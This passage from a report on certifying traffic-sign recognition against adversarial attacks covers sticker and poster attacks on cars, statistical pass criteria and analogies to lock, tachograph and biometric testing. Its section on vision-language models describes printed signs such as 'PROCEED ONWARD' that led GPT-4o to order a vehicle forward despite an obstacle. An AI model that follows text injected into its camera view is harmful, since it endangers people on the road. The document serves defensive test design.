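To see how memory would change the published results, Wang and colleagues printed altered stop signs and measured the attacks outdoors at distances from 0 to 30 metres. They tried each attack on the type of network it was designed for, with full access to that network, and on six others. They calculated SysHA for speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and for storage times from 0.05 seconds to one second, and averaged the results.

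| Hiding attack | Target network | Average over frames | SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | Full access | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | Full access | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | Full access | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| RP2 | Six others | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | Six others | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | Six others | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2's results fell so sharply because the attack worked mainly at long range. With full access, it hid the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres, but only 10 per cent of the time between 5 and 10 metres. The average over frames includes the long-range success, but a car with spatial memory would still read the sign when it got closer.

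These figures depend on how long a car needs to store a sign, which nobody has measured precisely. The experiment with the hidden signs showed that one second is enough but did not establish the minimum. For RP2 at 30 mph, the formula gives about 15 per cent if the car needs a full second and about 2 per cent if it needs half a second. Results at nearby distances may also be correlated, since a sticker that fools a network at 12 metres will often fool it at 11. In that case, multiplying the rates understates the danger of a hiding attack and overstates that of an appearing one.

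The direction of the change is more certain than its size. Wang and colleagues prove that if both kinds of attack have the same success rate at each chance, the appearing attack can never do worse than the hiding attack over the whole approach. With full access to the network, the hiding version of SIB fooled it in about three times as many frames as the appearing version. Including memory reversed that ranking, with the appearing version succeeding 87.6 per cent of the time and the hiding version 45.1 per cent. On the six other networks, the figures were 64.2 and 12.4 per cent.

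Memory can also remove most of the benefit of improving an attack. SIB nested a small pattern inside a large one so that a false sign would work both near and far. When Wang and colleagues added this design to RP2's appearing attack, the average success rate over frames rose from under 70 per cent to over 80. SysAA rose only from 98.2 to 100 per cent, because the simpler pattern already fooled the network at some point on nearly every approach.

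### False signs on two production cars

A year later, another group that included two of the same researchers tested an appearing attack on real cars. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a text-to-image model to design posters that resemble logos or street art. An attacker could put such a poster on a billboard or the back of a van without touching a real sign.

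They printed the posters 60 centimetres square and placed some directly ahead and others to the side. On a sunny afternoon, they drove two production cars from leading brands past them, ten times for each arrangement. An experimenter in the back seat watched the display for a 5 km/h speed limit or, on one of the cars, a warning of children crossing. After each run, they moved the car away from the site and made sure its memory had cleared, since a stored sign could otherwise count as a success on the next run. The false sign appeared on 97 per cent of runs.

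This fits the prediction that appearing attacks are the easier kind, but it can't be compared directly with the 6.67 per cent for hiding attacks because the cars, signs and attack methods were all different. A standard test would also need runs past a meaningless poster, since Thatcham's test cars in Britain sometimes showed a limit of 5 mph when nobody was attacking them.

The researchers checked whether people would mistake the posters for real signs. Of 121 participants, 21 per cent thought that the picture contained a real sign, compared with 90 per cent when the sign was genuine. Only 41 per cent thought the poster likely to appear in daily life, so a passer-by might well find it odd without seeing any danger in it.

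Ma and colleagues used a separate camera to test the stop sign poster in different light. It fooled the network in 85.4 per cent of frames in sunshine, 74.7 per cent under cloud and 47.8 per cent at night. They argue that memory would raise the night figure to 100 per cent in a car. That may be right, but they calculated that figure and ran the car tests only in daylight.

They also tested whether a false stop sign would make a simulated self-driving car brake. Their poster stopped the car in all ten runs, while three earlier patterns, including SIB's, never did. The software recognised SIB's pattern too late to act on it. A single detection is enough to display a false sign on the dashboard, but it must come early enough to affect the driving. SysAA does not account for this timing, so an attack could get a nearly perfect score even if it would hardly change the car's speed.

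### Signs with words on them

Some researchers want robots and cars to use vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in words. These models can reason about scenes that a conventional detector was not trained on, but they can also read any sentence that someone holds up in front of the camera.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this on a small robotic vehicle, not a production car. They put a second vehicle directly in front of it, so the correct command was to stop, and placed a printed sign with a message such as "PROCEED ONWARD" on that vehicle or beside the route. They varied the light and the positions, and counted how often the model issued a command to go ahead.

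| Model | No sign | Sign on the obstacle | Sign at the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

In one case GPT-4o's output included a warning that the vehicle could hit something if it moved forward, but also an instruction to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe. Better recognition would not have prevented this error, because the model had read the sign correctly.

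The attack depends on how the sign looks as well as what it says. In a driving task, a sign with the word "Proceed" failed in one set of colours and worked in another. Burbano and colleagues searched systematically for words, colours and positions that worked across many pictures. In a drone-landing task, plain signs misled GPT-4o 25.5 per cent of the time and optimised ones 72.75 per cent. The control runs on the robotic vehicle had no sign, so they cannot separate the effect of the command from the effect of having any printed text in view.

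Both models are now old, and neither was driving a car on sale. Alvaro Cardenas, one of the researchers, told UC Santa Cruz (2026) that he expects these models to play "a major role" in future robots. If he is right, the question will probably become more important.

*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes tests on edited street scenes in which the user told a model to drive ahead. In one scene, the model turned right because of an advertising billboard that read "TURN RIGHT". In another, it drove past a genuine "Road Closed" sign. A test for such a system would need both cases, because a model that ignored all written text would pass the billboard case but fail the road closure case.

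People who interfere with driverless taxis have so far used much simpler methods. San Vicente (2026) reports in *Un mystérieux conducteur de Lyft harcèle les robotaxis Waymo* that a man in Denver has trapped Waymo's cars with traffic cones in order to throw eggs at them. Waymo has counted at least 30 such attacks since it launched there in September 2026 and attributes all of them to him. The cones are real, and a car that stops for them has presumably recognised them correctly. An attack success rate that counts misread objects would therefore be zero, even though the man succeeds in trapping the cars.

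### Testing the camera and testing the car

European law already approves a part separately from the vehicle it is fitted to, as with headlamps and the adaptive beams that use them. Sign recognition needs the same division. A test of the camera and its network can cover thousands of combinations of distance, angle and light, and can identify the conditions in which an attack works. A test of the car shows whether it displays the wrong sign to the driver or its cruise control adopts the wrong speed. Neither test can replace the other, because an attack that fools the network in 57 per cent of frames may hide a sign on only 7 per cent of approaches, and one with a much lower rate per frame may make a false sign appear on most approaches.

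Two cars with identical cameras could even give opposite results when a sign's number is misread, as with McAfee's 85. Wang and colleagues point out that the outcome depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. If the car keeps its first reading, the attacker's pattern has to work from far away, but if the car uses its last reading, the pattern only has to work close to the sign.

If a laboratory knew how a car stores its sign readings, it could use the camera results to predict how often an attack would change the display. It could then check the prediction with a limited number of drives at normal road speeds. Technical services in the EU may already inspect a product's software, so type approval could require the manufacturer to declare how long the car takes to store a sign, when it clears the sign and which reading prevails.

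The number of drives will stay small in any case. Wang and colleagues needed more than two hours per car to make three runs past each of 14 signs, because they had to circle back and change the sign by hand. They estimated that 30 runs per sign would take at least ten hours, and the daylight would change completely in that time.

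## Approval tests that already include an attacker

Regulators have approved car locks for decades, even though an attacker can always choose something the test omits. They also certify devices whose own users can make money by cheating them. The European speed limit test leaves out damaged signs, but it could include some even though it can't cover every attack.

### Locks, immobilisers and alarms

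Force is the easiest attack to include in a test. *Regulation No 116* (2012), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires a steering lock to withstand a torque of 300 newton metres in either direction. On a steering wheel 38 centimetres across, that is like hanging 160 kilograms from the rim. A lock that slips under load must withstand only 100 newton metres, and one that lets the wheel spin freely must withstand 200. The lock must still pass after 2,500 locking cycles in each direction.

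The regulation sets limits for other kinds of attack too:

| Attack | What the device must withstand |
|---|---|
| Turning the lock with the wrong key | No movement below 2.45 newton metres |
| Trying other people's keys | Usually at least 1,000 key combinations |
| Trying electronic codes | At least 50,000 codes, with a code that changes after each use, at least ten days needed to try them all, or both |
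| Driving off against locked brakes | Brakes that hold the loaded car on a 20 per cent slope |
| Reaching in through an open window | An alarm that sounds when a panel of 20 by 15 centimetres moves 30 centimetres into the car at 0.4 metres a second |

The panel represents a thief's arm, and the whole movement takes three quarters of a second. The test applies to alarms that monitor the inside of the car. These alarms must also stay silent when the tester strikes the bodywork or a window five times, half a second apart, with a hemisphere about as hard as tyre rubber, and when someone walks round the closed car touching it. A test of sign recognition would likewise need to check ordinary performance as well as resistance to attack, because a camera could resist every sticker by ignoring most signs.

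The limits work because the committee expressed each attack as a physical quantity. It could not do this for everything a thief might try, so the regulation also has a general clause, which says that nobody should be able to defeat the lock "rapidly and without attracting attention", for example with cheap, easily hidden tools that anyone can buy. The clause does not define "rapidly" in seconds or list the tools. The UN split the regulation into three in 2021, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Protection of motor vehicles against unauthorized use* (2021) records, and all three keep the clause. PSQCA's *Uniform Technical Prescriptions Concerning Approval of Immobilizers* (2022), the Pakistani edition of Regulation 162, adds that replacing a major part to get round the immobiliser must be "difficult and time consuming", which one laboratory could take to mean ten minutes and another an hour.

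### Five minutes with a list of tools

Canada's criteria for immobilisers, which American regulations reproduce in the text published by FindLaw, limit the tester's tools and time. The permitted tools include a hammer, screwdriver, hacksaw, wire cutters, cordless drill and battery-operated angle grinder. The immobiliser must resist being disarmed or bypassed with these tools for at least five minutes in the car, or two and a half minutes on a workbench.

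The criteria also limit guessing. An immobiliser with 50,000 fixed codes may process no more than 5,000 in 24 hours, which gives a thief a 10 per cent chance of finding the right one in a day. If the codes change or are encrypted, the manufacturer may instead show that the chance is no more than 4 per cent. In both cases the regulator accepts that some attacks will succeed and limits their chance of success, as a robustness test for cameras would have to do.

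Two laboratories can compare results if they use the same tools and time limit, but the criteria do not specify who uses the tools, and skill can matter a great deal. In an early American trial, an amateur got a locked car moving in 50 seconds. The researchers then fitted a better lock and gave the car to a retired professional thief, who gave up after nearly 17 minutes. Both the lock and the thief changed, so if the professional was more skilled, the difference in times understates how much the lock improved.

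The test also misses attacks that need tools outside its list, which includes no laptop or radio equipment. An immobiliser that withstands an angle grinder for five minutes can still let thieves drive away at once if they use a relay attack, passing signals between the car and a key inside the owner's house. The immobiliser must not respond to a replay of its last five codes, but a relay attack gives the car a fresh and valid code.

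Leaving the attacker out altogether is worse, as car thefts in the United States suggest. The country does not require carmakers to meet the five-minute criteria. NHTSA's *Exemption From Vehicle Theft Prevention Standard* (2016) added them to a procedure for exempting cars with immobilisers from another anti-theft rule. In October 2023, Safety Research & Strategies' *Petition for Rulemaking to Amend FMVSS 114* (2023) reported that amateurs were stealing Hyundai and Kia cars in minutes without special tools. It asked for stricter performance requirements in the compliance test for the main theft protection standard. Even a short trial with a screwdriver would probably have exposed the weakness.

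### Three certificates for one recorder

A tachograph records how long a lorry or coach driver has driven and rested. The people best placed to tamper with it are the driver and the employer, who have unlimited access to it and can earn more by hiding excess hours. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016) sets the rules for approval. Its technical annex, *Requirements for construction, testing, installation, and inspection* (2020), normally requires three certificates before an authority may approve a model:

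- **Functional.** A laboratory checks that the equipment records and displays what the rules require. The certificate lists every test and its result.
- **Security.** Evaluators check that the equipment resists a stated kind of attacker.
- **Interoperability.** A single laboratory, working for the Commission, tries the equipment with all the other approved models and with every generation still in use.

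The interoperability laboratory registers a request only when the manufacturer already has the other two certificates. The certificate it issues lapses after six months if no type approval follows. The manufacturer must report any change to the hardware or software before using it, and the authority can then ask for new certificates.

Separate certificates for function and security let each laboratory use the method that suits what it is testing. A functional test can follow a script, while a security evaluation needs people who look for weaknesses. European regulators could do the same for sign recognition by keeping the present track and road tests as the functional part and adding a separate certificate for altered signs.

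For security, the Commission relies on the Common Criteria, an international system for evaluating IT products. It applies to the vehicle unit, the driver's card, the motion sensor and the external satellite receiver. Each component has a protection profile, a document that lists the threats the component must withstand. The manufacturer writes a more detailed version for its own product, but may not amend or delete the threats. It therefore can't get a certificate by leaving out the attack most likely to defeat its product, whereas a carmaker that chose its own threat model for a test with stickers could.

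The rules also require AVA_VAN.5, the most demanding vulnerability analysis in the Common Criteria. *Scheme Note 11* from CSEC, Sweden's certification body for IT security, points out that the description of AVA_VAN.5 differs from that of the level below only in requiring the product to resist an attacker with "high" rather than "moderate" attack potential. How demanding the requirement is therefore depends entirely on how evaluators measure attack potential.

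### Scoring an attack by its effort

Evaluators score the effort an attack takes. The driver's tachograph card is a smartcard, and ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out how to do this for such products. It uses five main factors:

- the time the attack takes
- the expertise it needs, from a layman to an expert who can invent new techniques
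- how much the attacker must know about the target beyond what is public
- how much access to the target, or how many samples of it, the attacker needs
- the equipment, from ordinary tools to custom-built machines

Each factor earns points for identification, which means working out the attack and showing that it succeeds, and for exploitation, which means repeating it on another card. ENISA assumes that a different person repeats it, using a complete set of instructions from the first. The points for time are as follows:

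| Time needed | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Less than an hour | 0 | 0 |
| Less than a day | 1 | 3 |
| Less than a week | 2 | 4 |
| Less than a month | 3 | 6 |
| More than a month | 5 | 8 |
| More than four months (exceptional cases) | 6 | 10 |

Time spent on repetition counts for more than time spent on invention. An attack that takes three weeks to invent and ten minutes to repeat gets 3 points for time, but it gets 6 if the durations are reversed. This makes sense for a bank or a transport authority, which can tolerate the loss of one card more easily than a method that works on all of them. If the attacker extracts a master key that every card shares, exploitation earns no points. A sticker that fools every car with the same software would be similar, because the only remaining work is to print more of them.

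The evaluators add up the points for the whole attack. They do not have to carry out every step if the complete attack is clearly realistic. They estimate how long the easiest route would take, even if they spent less time on it themselves. ENISA expects testing of a new chip to take about three person-months. Evaluators may work with samples whose secrets they already know, but they must account for this in the score. A white-box test of a camera's network would be comparable to testing with such samples.

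### A sticker on the same scale

No certification body has scored a sticker attack on a road sign, so the following figures are only illustrative. They use the general Common Criteria scale, which is for products other than smartcards and gives one set of points for the whole attack. One attacker computes a new pattern on a substitute network and tests it on a rented car, while the other prints a published pattern.

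| Factor | New pattern | Points | Published pattern | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Two weeks to a month | 4 | Less than a day | 0 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 | Layman | 0 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public information | 0 | Public information | 0 |
| Access | Several days with the car | 4 | A few minutes at the roadside | 1 |
| Equipment | Ordinary computer and printer | 0 | Printer | 0 |
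| **Total** | | **14** | | **1** |

On this scale, a product resists attackers with "basic" potential if its easiest practical attack scores at least 10. The threshold is 14 for "enhanced-basic", 20 for "moderate" and 25 for "high". A camera whose easiest attack scored 14 would fall well short of the level required of a tachograph. If the published pattern worked, the camera would fail at every level. The cars that McAfee fooled with a strip of black tape would also fail at every level, because the placement of the tape is now public.

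A small difference of opinion can change the verdict. If the evaluator thought the new pattern needed only a proficient attacker, not an expert, the total would fall from 14 to 11. If another evaluator thought the pattern needed two months and specialised computing equipment, the total would rise to 21. The three totals are in three different bands, and none of the assumptions is unreasonable.

Common Criteria evaluations have a procedure for such disagreements. The evaluators write down the reasons for each score, the developer may challenge them, and the certification body decides if the two cannot agree. That settles the individual case, but another country's body might decide differently. CSEC found that version 3.1, revision 3, of the common evaluation method contained no procedure for AVA_VAN.5, so it wrote its own guidelines. ENISA's document is partly meant to make practice more consistent,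 and its points tables and worked examples reduce the need for individual judgment without removing it.

Despite this weakness, the score offers a way to define the class of attacks that a robustness claim covers. If c(a) is the effort score of an attack a, and T is the threshold, the class is:

A = {a | c(a) < T}

The claim would then be that no attack in this class succeeds more often than the permitted rate r. A laboratory could apply this limit to stickers, projected light and false signs, whereas a limit on sticker size would apply only to stickers.

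The evaluator still needs a success rate alongside the score, because a sticker may work at 20 metres and fail at ten, whereas a stolen key either opens the system or does not. Before scoring the effort of producing an attack, the evaluator must decide what counts as a working one, including how often it has to change what the car displays. Evaluators also cannot tell from the score whether they found the easiest attack in A, although a long search by a skilled team makes it more likely that they did.

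### Fake faces and fingerprints

Tests of biometric sensors come closest to the case of altered signs, because the attacker holds a physical object in front of a sensor. It may be a photograph of the owner's face, a mask, or a fingerprint cast in gelatine. The international standard for these tests, ISO/IEC 30107-3, groups fakes made in the same way into what it calls a species. The tester calculates the error rate for each species separately and reports the highest within a given level of attack potential:

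E = max (kₛ / nₛ)

Here nₛ is the number of attempts with fakes of species s, and kₛ is the number that the sensor accepts as a real face or finger. The maximum matters because an attacker who knows the results will use the species that works best. Suppose that a sensor accepts 2 per cent of attempts with each of 13 species and 60 per cent with a fourteenth. The average is only about 6 per cent, but an attacker who uses the fourteenth species will succeed in about 60 per cent of attempts.

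The standard describes how to test but leaves others to set the pass criterion. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, set one in its first biometric certification requirements in 2018. The laboratory had to test 14 species, six that were easy to make and eight that were harder. For each species, it made ten attempts against each of 15 people, and the sensor could accept no more than 20 per cent of those 150 attempts. FIDO has since tightened the limit.

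FIDO sorts types of attack by much the same factors as the Common Criteria. Attacks at the easiest level, such as a printed photograph or a face shown on a phone, take a layman less than a day with ordinary equipment. Those at the middle level, such as silicone fingers and videos of a moving face, take up to a week and some skill. The original test left out the hardest level, which includes masks that take an expert longer to make. A buyer can therefore see roughly how much of an attacker's effort the certificate covers.

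Applied to signs, this method would give very different results from the averages in most publications. In the tests on production cars by Wang and colleagues, the average of 6.67 per cent came from two combinations, both of which hid stop signs from the same car on every run. For that car, the result for the worst type of attack would be 100 per cent. This finding would matter most to the car's owner, but the average hides it. The number of runs needed for a certificate would depend on the statistics of worst-case results.

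The parallel is limited because a gelatine finger usually follows a general recipe that does not depend on the sensor, while an adversarial patch is optimised against a particular network. A catalogue of ready-made patterns would therefore be a weak test, as the REAP results for hardened detectors suggest, and a manufacturer could train its camera on those patterns. The catalogue should instead list methods, such as "stickers covering up to a tenth of the sign, computed on a substitute network", and the laboratory should compute new patterns for every camera it tests.

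### Fraud after certification

Drivers and hauliers have long cheated certified tachographs. One of the simplest ways is to put a strong magnet beside the motion sensor on the gearbox. The sensor stops registering the turning gears, and the tachograph records a rest while the lorry is moving. CSEC's *Scheme Note 20* (2015) explains that those sensors already had to undergo a formal security evaluation under an older standard, ITSEC.

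The magnet changes what the sensor measures, so the equipment encrypts and stores false information even though the encryption protecting the sensor's messages to the vehicle unit remains unbroken. A sticker on a sign similarly changes what a camera captures. An evaluation focused on software, keys and access to the car's data network could miss both attacks.

The EU responded by changing the equipment as well as the tests. Later rules required a second, independent source of motion data, and current tachographs compare the motion sensor's readings with satellite positioning. Inspectors can also query a passing lorry by radio and stop it if the data look suspicious. These measures make the magnet much less useful, though someone determined to cheat can still try to falsify both sources.

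This history is evidence that a certificate can't guarantee security. It is weaker evidence against certification itself, because nobody knows how much fraud there would have been with uncertified tachographs. Even the trend is uncertain, because inspectors find only some of the manipulation.

### Keeping the test up to date

Fixed lists of attacks go out of date quickly. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 161* (2021) kept the torque limits and numbers of lock codes from the 2012 text, although thieves had by then taken up electronic methods. The UN adopted provisions for digital keys in November 2021, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R116* (2021), and the Netherlands proposed changes to the immobiliser rules for automated vehicles in April 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). But both deal mainly with new kinds of legitimate use. Attacks on a car's electronics now come largely under UN Regulation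 155 on cybersecurity, which relies on audits.

Biometric testing has the same difficulty. Its catalogue covers objects shown to the sensor, but an attacker can now bypass the camera and feed a forged video into the software. Testers needed a separate specification for this, which CEN published in 2024. Rules that let evaluators devise their own attacks adapt sooner, because they can use a new technique in the next evaluation without a change in the law. But two evaluations a year apart may not have used the same attacks, so their results are harder to compare. A laboratory could combine the two approaches by running a fixed set of attacks on every camera and then spending a fixed number of weeks looking for new ones.

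Attacks also become easier as people share them, and ENISA's rules allow for this. When evaluators invent a technique, the effort of developing it counts towards the score at first. The certification body then sets a date after which that effort no longer adds points for time or expertise. The same attack on the same card then scores lower, and a card that would have passed may fail. In the illustration above, publication alone reduced a sticker's score from 14 to 1.

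An expiry date forces someone to review a protection profile again. BSI (2021), the German information security office, certified the profile for the tachograph's vehicle unit, which is valid until 29 June 2031. But equipment can stay in lorries after the document expires. The *Common Criteria Protection Profile* for a newer version, by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, has to provide for communication with older generations because operators replace them gradually. New equipment can therefore retain old protocols, and an attacker may look for them there.

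The tachograph rules also cover security mechanisms that become obsolete. If the certification bodies refuse to certify new equipment for that reason, authorities must continue to approve it as long as no lawful alternative exists. The member state must inform the Commission, which must start work within twelve months of the approval on restoring the original level of security. Without this exception, there might be no new tachographs for new lorries, but it allows an approved product to go without a security certificate for a time.

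These arrangements would be harder to maintain for cars. Issuers normally replace a generation of smartcards after three to five years, according to ENISA, so a newly discovered attack works only for a limited time. Speed assistance has to stay reliable for 14 years, so a sign reader approved today would still be on the road after several rounds of new attacks. The manufacturer would have to update its software, and the laboratory would have to test it again, for the original score to remain meaningful.

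## Pass criteria when an attacker chooses the conditions

In the FIDO Alliance's first fingerprint test, a sensor could pass if it accepted no more than 20 per cent of 150 attempts with each kind of fake. A regulator who wants a similar limit for cameras must decide how many drives past an altered sign to require and how many wrong readings to allow. A standard calculation exists for one altered sign under fixed conditions, but it is much harder to draw conclusions about signs that nobody has tested.

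### Repeated trials of one sign

Suppose a car drives past the same altered sign n times and misreads it each time with probability p, independently of the other runs. The probability of exactly k misreadings is:

P(k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs go wrong. The tester knows k and wants to estimate p. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range calculated from the result by a method whose ranges contain the true p at least 95 times in 100.

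The 2018 stickers fooled the German network from 12 of 15 camera positions. Even if those had been 15 repeats of one trial, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate would be 52 to 96 per cent, so the attack might work little more than half the time or nearly always.

When a test produces no misreadings, the tester needs only an upper limit. This is the value of p at which a clean result would have a probability of just 5 per cent:

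(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If an attack fails in all three test runs, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its success rate is 63 per cent. When Wang and colleagues tested production cars, 28 combinations of attack and car never worked in three runs, but any one of them could still work on more than half of all drives.

The car needs 59 runs without a misreading to show that p is below 5 per cent. Nuclear engineers use the same arithmetic to decide how many times to run a computer model of a reactor. *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) lists the number of runs needed when a test tolerates some results beyond the limit. The table applies these numbers to a car. The last column, calculated from the formula for P(k), gives the chance that a car with a true misreading rate of 1 per cent would pass.

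| Misreadings allowed | Runs needed | Chance that a 1% car passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% |

All five tests protect equally well against approving a bad car, but the short ones reject many good cars. Hallee and Metzroth recommend 153 runs for their reactor models, partly because the result is more repeatable than with 59 runs.

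Stricter limits quickly become impractical. According to the documentation for the engineering software library *reliability*, showing that a failure rate is below 0.1 per cent takes 2,995 trials without a failure. Wang and colleagues needed over two hours for 42 runs, so at their pace, testing a single altered sign would take more than 140 hours of driving.

Showing that an attack works takes far fewer runs. Five misreadings in five runs are enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that an attack succeeds more than half the time.

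### Why video frames are not separate trials

The calculation assumes independent runs, but the frames of a video are not independent. At 30 km/h, a car moves 28 centimetres between consecutive frames if its camera records 30 frames a second. Both frames show the same print in the same light from almost the same place, so if the network misreads one, it will probably misread the other.

Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size:

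n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Here n is the total number of frames, m is the number from each drive, and ρ is the correlation between frames of the same drive, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). The 2018 drive-by result of 84.8 per cent could come from 28 successes in 33 frames. If the frames were independent, the interval would be 68 to 95 per cent. If they all came from one drive, they would be equivalent to about eight independent trials with a ρ of 0.1, or about two with a ρ of 0.5.

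For a production car, it is simpler to count each approach as one trial, take the number on the display as the result, and clear the car's memory between trials.

Whole drives can also be too similar. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, every combination worked either on all three runs or on none, and the signs that fooled the car in the Negev desert did so on almost every lap. Results seem to vary more between signs and cars than between repeats. If so, fifty-nine identical drives on one afternoon would add little to the first few, and their results would apply only to that afternoon's light. The tester learns more by randomizing the speed, lane position and time of day for each run.

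### The limit for emergency braking

UN Regulation 152, on automatic emergency braking, already limits the share of failed runs. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's consultation draft of *Australian Design Rule 98/02* reprints the regulation's 02 series of amendments. The test car drives towards another car, a child-sized dummy or a dummy cyclist. It is tested both fully loaded and with little more than the driver and test equipment on board. The speeds below are for passenger cars. The last two columns follow from the rules on repeating runs.

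| Target | Speeds, fully loaded (km/h) | Speeds, lightly loaded (km/h) | Planned runs | Failed runs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary car | 20, 40, 60 | 20, 42, 60 | 12 | 2, including runs with a moving car |
| Car moving at 20 km/h | 30, 60 | 30, 60 | 8 | See above |
| Child crossing at 5 km/h | 20, 40, 60 | 20, 42, 60 | 12 | 1 |
| Cyclist crossing at 15 km/h | 20, 38, 60 | 20, 40, 60 | 12 | 3 |

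The test car must avoid the moving car at every test speed and the other targets at the two lower speeds. At 60 km/h, it may hit the stationary car or the child target at up to 35 km/h and the cyclist target at up to 40 km/h.

The technical service tests each combination of target, speed and load twice. If one of the two runs fails, the service may repeat it once, and the combination passes if two runs succeed. Failed runs may make up no more than 10 per cent of runs with cars, 10 per cent of runs with the child and 20 per cent of runs with the cyclist. The European Union (2024) has published the same speeds and percentages.

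The carmakers' association OICA supported this "statistical approach", according to minutes reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, but the UN working party at first postponed it. A paper listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Light vehicle AEBS* (2019) argued for a limited number of repeats to compensate for outside influences on the test. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2020) records that the working party adopted robustness provisions in February 2020.

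If a car fails each run with the child independently with probability q, its chance of passing is:

P(pass) = (1 − q)¹² · (1 + 12q)

A car passes if all 12 planned runs succeed, or if one fails and its repeat succeeds. A car with a 10 per cent chance of failing each run would pass 62 per cent of the time. A pass shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the car's chance of failing a run is below about 32 per cent.

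The authorities consider more than the count. The manufacturer must document that the system performs reliably, and the technical service must help to find the cause of every failed run. If the set-up did not cause the failure, the service may test at other speeds. The runs also produce measurements that show how comfortably a car passed. A car that stops two metres short and one that stops two centimetres short both pass, but the first has a much larger margin. A sign reader's display gives no such measurement, because the number it shows is simply right or wrong.

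The rule on repeats would need to change for a test with an attacker, because a sticker that fools the car in one of three drives has worked once, whereas a gust of wind may excuse one failed braking run. A laboratory should discard a run only if its records show a fault in the set-up, and it should make that decision without knowing what the car displayed.

The braking tests also take place in favourable conditions. The road is flat and dry, the light is at least 1,000 lux (2,000 for the child and cyclist tests), and the car may not drive towards a low sun. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020) acknowledges in the introduction to its original text that approval cannot cover all traffic conditions. Unlike a pedestrian, an attacker would look for the conditions in which a car fails to brake.

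### The average and the worst case

Let p(a, θ) be the probability that attack a works under condition θ, where θ stands for a particular combination of speed, light, lane position and so on. Let w(θ) be the share of drives that take place under that condition. The success rate S(a), which the two claims at the start concerned, is then an average:

S(a) = Σ w(θ) · p(a, θ)

A robustness claim concerns the highest such average over all attacks in the class A:

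S_max = max S(a), for all a in A

The tester can put an upper limit on S(a) by random sampling, without trying every condition. If the tester draws each run's conditions at random in the proportions w, each run fails with probability S(a), and 59 runs without a failure show that S(a) is below 5 per cent.

The best attack the laboratory finds gives only a lower limit on S_max, because the laboratory may have missed a better one. Testing can therefore refute a claim of robustness, but it can confirm one only for the attacks in the test.

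C1, one of the production cars, read six altered stop signs correctly on three runs each. These 18 runs put an upper limit of 15 per cent on the average success rate of the six attacks. The upper limit for the best of the six is 63 per cent, because only three runs tested each sign. The results give no upper limit for an altered sign that was not tested.

Testing randomly drawn attacks does not help much. If 59 patches drawn at random from the class all fail, the laboratory can be confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the patches in the class work. But a grid of 20 by 20 black or white squares allows about 10¹²⁰ patterns. If one in a billion worked, such a sample would almost certainly miss them all, while leaving an attacker about 10¹¹¹ to find. Attackers also use the gradient of a substitute network to guide their search towards patterns that work.

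Pál and Makai (2005) raised a related objection to the use of 59 runs in nuclear safety. When engineers repeat the search for the limiting value, they get a higher one with "non-negligible probability", because the worst result found so far is seldom the worst possible. If two teams each take the worst of 59 random runs, the second team's result is worse than the first's half the time.

The attacker may also choose some of the conditions. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that a change that is harmless in one pose, viewpoint or light can be hazardous in another. Suppose a sticker always works at dusk and never at any other time, and dusk makes up 3 per cent of the drives. An attacker who puts it up at dusk will fool every car, but S(a) is only 3 per cent, which meets a limit of 5 per cent. There is also a 17 per cent chance that 59 random runs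 will include no successful attack.

A better definition would treat anything the attacker can choose, such as the street and the hour, as part of the attack a. The average would then cover only what the attacker cannot control, such as the car's speed and position in the lane. This makes the claim stronger but gives the laboratory a larger class of attacks to search.

### Defences that withstood only the old attacks

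The record of published defences suggests that new attacks are often much better than existing ones, so a fixed set of attacks may not be good enough. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences presented at a single conference. Seven relied on hiding the gradient, for example with a non-differentiable processing step. Ordinary attacks failed because they had no useful gradient to follow, but the network was no harder to fool. The three researchers replaced such steps with smooth approximations, followed the gradient of those, and broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

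Attacks designed around a particular defence are called adaptive. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues used them to break 13 defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks on them. The team chose the 13 as teaching examples, so the result does not show what share of all defences would fail. The same year, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues reported that simple attacks designed with full knowledge of the defence broke most existing defences against patches, which cleaned up the picture before the network processed it.

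Most of this work involved image files, which an attacker can alter more precisely than a street sign. The lesson about test design still applies, because all these defences had passed the tests their inventors chose. The hardened detectors in the REAP benchmark showed the same weakness on a smaller scale when the researchers computed a new patch for each sign.

Even a well-known attack may be a poor test if its software is faulty. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, a system for comparing gradient-based attacks. The researchers ran 102 attacks against nine networks on two image datasets. Every attack had the same limit on calculations, and AttackBench kept each attack's best result within that limit rather than its last.

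For each network, they plotted how accuracy fell as the attacker made larger changes to the picture. They combined the best results of all the attacks into one lowest curve and scored each attack by how close its own curve came to it. An attack that matched the lowest curve throughout would score 100 per cent.

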